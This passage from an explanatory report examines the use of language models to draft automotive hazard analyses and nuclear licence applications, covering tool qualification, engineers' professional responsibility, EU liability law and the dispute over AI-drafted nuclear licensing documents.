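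A company can reduce the evidence it needs by limiting what the model does. If engineers finish their HARA first and the model may only suggest additions, its bad suggestions waste time, but any hazards it misses take nothing away from the engineers' analysis. The company could then reasonably argue for TD1, or even TI1, provided engineers check each addition and don't search less carefully because they expect the model to help.

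DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, offers much the same choice. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) describes controlling tool errors under both standards either by verifying the tool's output by hand or by qualifying the tool. DO-330 has five qualification levels, and the level depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is. Aircraft makers carry out their hazard analyses under separate guidance, so DO-330 is mainly a comparison here.

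Under both standards, the user is responsible for qualification, though a supplier can help by providing documents such as requirements, control flow and test reports. The developer of a language model could provide test reports but would struggle to write requirements that define the correct list of hazards for a car it has never seen.

### Changing versions and varying answers

A company that qualifies a compiler can check the version number to see whether it still has the same tool, but a language model accessed over the internet may change without notice. Yang and Wang could not rule this out when Opus 5's results fell between rounds of their mechanics tests. A company in the same position could not be sure that its test results still applied to the model it was using.

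It could instead store its own copy of a model with published weights and fix all the settings, although such a model may be weaker than the best commercial one. It could also contract for a fixed version and repeat the tests before each project. Either way, it should keep the prompts and answers so that an assessor can see them.

Fixed settings can make answers more repeatable, but a model that omits the same hazard every time is no safer than one that omits it occasionally. Variation can even help. Suppose a car has 20 hazards, and each run of a model finds each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that a single run finds all 20 is

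0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If the company merges three runs, the chance of missing any particular hazard falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%, and the chance of finding all 20 is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

Repeated runs of one model are unlikely to be independent. If the model always misses a hazard, a hundred runs will not find it. The company should therefore test the whole procedure it intends to use, including the number of runs and the way it merges their results, and count missed hazards across complete cases.

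### What an engineer's signature means

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a document must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", which excludes an engineer who only reviews documents after others have prepared them. This is a serious problem for any process in which a model writes the hazard analysis and an engineer reads it at the end.

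*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by NSPE's ethics board, applies the definition to the case of an engineer it calls Engineer A. Engineer A had used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans for changes to a site. Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and omitted safety features required by local regulations.

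The board accepted the use of AI for the report in principle, because Engineer A had checked the report thoroughly. But it faulted Engineer A for omitting technical citations and for uploading the client's private information without permission. The board also accepted AI-drafted plans in principle, but held that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge.

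The opinion compares a model to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. The comparison is useful, though a model may be replaced before anyone learns which mistakes it tends to make, whereas a supervisor can learn this about an intern over months. The board is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it treats the AI's contribution as having warranted disclosure, but it concludes that there is no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

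State rules can be more specific. In North Carolina, an engineer must have "full professional knowledge of and control over" the work and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a training presentation from the state's transport department. The state's licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, requires engineers to keep "complete responsibility for the work, regardless of the degree of AI assistance" in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers must also keep calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs to show that they were in charge.

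These rules effectively require the engineer to have causal understanding, even if the model has none. An engineer who signs a controllability rating of C1 should be able to explain what the rating would be if the pedestrian were 15 metres away instead of 33. An engineer who can only repeat the model's explanation does not have full professional knowledge of the work.

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) similarly states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable" and that the civil engineer "must maintain responsibility". According to an article in the society's magazine (ASCE, 2025), relying too much on AI may also tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence.

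In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) places a comparable duty on companies. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) quotes its principle FP.4: "Dutyholders must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" of a site. The Nuclear Institute, a UK professional body, has called for guidance on using generative AI to support safety cases, the structured arguments that a plant is acceptably safe.

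No licensing board appears to have publicly disciplined an engineer over AI-drafted work. In the Hyatt Regency case, probably the closest precedent, Missouri's board revoked two engineers' licences, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision. The engineers had argued that custom allowed them to leave connection design to the steel fabricator, but the court held that custom did not remove their responsibility. An engineer who blamed a language model would make a similar argument, with the added difficulty that no board can discipline the model.

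### EU machinery and liability law

The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, makes the manufacturer responsible for a machine's risk assessment. The assessment must cover the machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and estimate how severe and how probable any injury would be. The manufacturer must then remove the hazards or reduce the risks, record the procedure in the technical documentation, and keep that documentation for at least ten years.

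The EU Machinery Regulation has no separate test for a risk assessment that a language model helped to write. Its provisions on self-evolving behaviour concern AI built into the machine. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, remains in force, and it also requires a risk assessment.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that it used a well-tested language model and reviewed the output carefully.

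Unless national law excludes this defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a hazard described in an obscure journal may count against a manufacturer whose language model failed to list it. A person whose injury is slow to appear may have up to 25 years to bring a claim, instead of the usual ten.

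Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it does not. The evidence could plausibly include the prompts, the model's drafts and the rows that reviewers deleted from the analysis. A record showing that the model listed the fatal hazard and an engineer removed it would look bad for the company in court. Destroying such records would probably be worse, and the company also needs them to learn how well its reviewers work.

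The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person might try to sue the model's developer too. But a model that helped draft a HARA is not a component of the car, and it is unclear how courts would handle such a claim.

### The dispute over nuclear licensing

Companies that want to build a nuclear reactor must convince a regulator that it will be safe, and the documents can take years to prepare and review. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, a presentation from Argonne National Laboratory, Dave (2026) reports that this process cost the reactor company NuScale $500 million and took seven years. The targets are $10 million and 18 months. Dave analysed more than 1,200 documents and found that exchanges of information dominate dealings between applicants and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Language models might speed up this part of the work.

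*Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) describes the main demonstration so far. Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, converted a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application in one day, a task that typically takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then reviewed the result and found that it had quality and depth, and that the tool had identified gaps in its information.

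Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) gives a more modest account. The reviewer thought the document was what one would expect of a "Revision 0", or first draft. The tool also had some trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a coolant should normally stay between 300 and 350°C and must never exceed 400°C. Listing 400°C as the top of the normal range would remove the whole 50-degree margin, even if every number in the document came from a genuine source.

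People who use these tools also stress the need for review. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory built models that the NRC uses to evaluate a reactor in Wyoming. He said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert remains responsible. If only the formatting is left, the expert can finish quickly, but finding a missing accident sequence may require repeating much of the analysis.

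Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to the whole approach. They see the documents as a way to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. A company that generates the documents with a model may satisfy the format without gaining that understanding. They cite a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe a diagram from a licence application, and argue that anyone who needed that help would not be qualified to work on the application.

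They also expect convincing text with subtle errors to get past reviewers, and think checking it properly could take longer than writing it. They cite a NASA review that found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work. The AI Now Institute has since called for a federal ban in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. But these were older models answering without documents, whereas Gordian works from source documents and cites them. A score on factual questions is also not comparable to the reliability of a safety system. Their security objection, that giving a model sensitive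 reactor designs could help someone build nuclear weapons, doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. The Gordian demonstration avoided this problem by using openly available documents, and the Department of Energy accepts that work on real applications would need a secure environment.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Gordian started from safety analyses that experts had already written, so people had done most of the causal reasoning. The demonstration supports using a model to reorganise an existing analysis, though the confusion over safety limits shows that even this requires some understanding of what the numbers are for. The demonstration is not evidence that a model can work out how a new reactor might fail. The department also plans an AI "reviewing agent" to check generated documents against NRC guidance. Like the export checks in Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool,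 this agent could catch missing sections without showing that the analysis is right.

The NRC has taken neither side. It says its October 2024 assessment found the existing rules "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, though some areas might need clearer guidance. The agency's summary sets no separate test for AI-drafted applications, so applicants have to meet the same safety requirements however they write the documents. ONR has not settled its position either. ONR (2026) published findings from AI workshops but stressed that they were not a formal regulatory position. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes the UK regulators as finding "limited established relevant good practice" to judge AI against.

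NRC staff also use language models. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes an in-house tool for "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment" when reviewers assess requests to raise a reactor's output. If applicants and reviewers rely on similar models, both may overlook the same hazard. Experienced staff are the obvious protection against this, but the NRC is losing them. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

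The licensing process could supply some of the missing evidence. Mandelli of Idaho National Laboratory explains that when an application is inconsistent, the NRC sends the company a formal request for additional information. The agency could compare the requests prompted by AI-drafted applications with those prompted by conventional ones, and separate questions about presentation from questions about hazards. It could also record whether the company's engineers can answer them without going back to the model.
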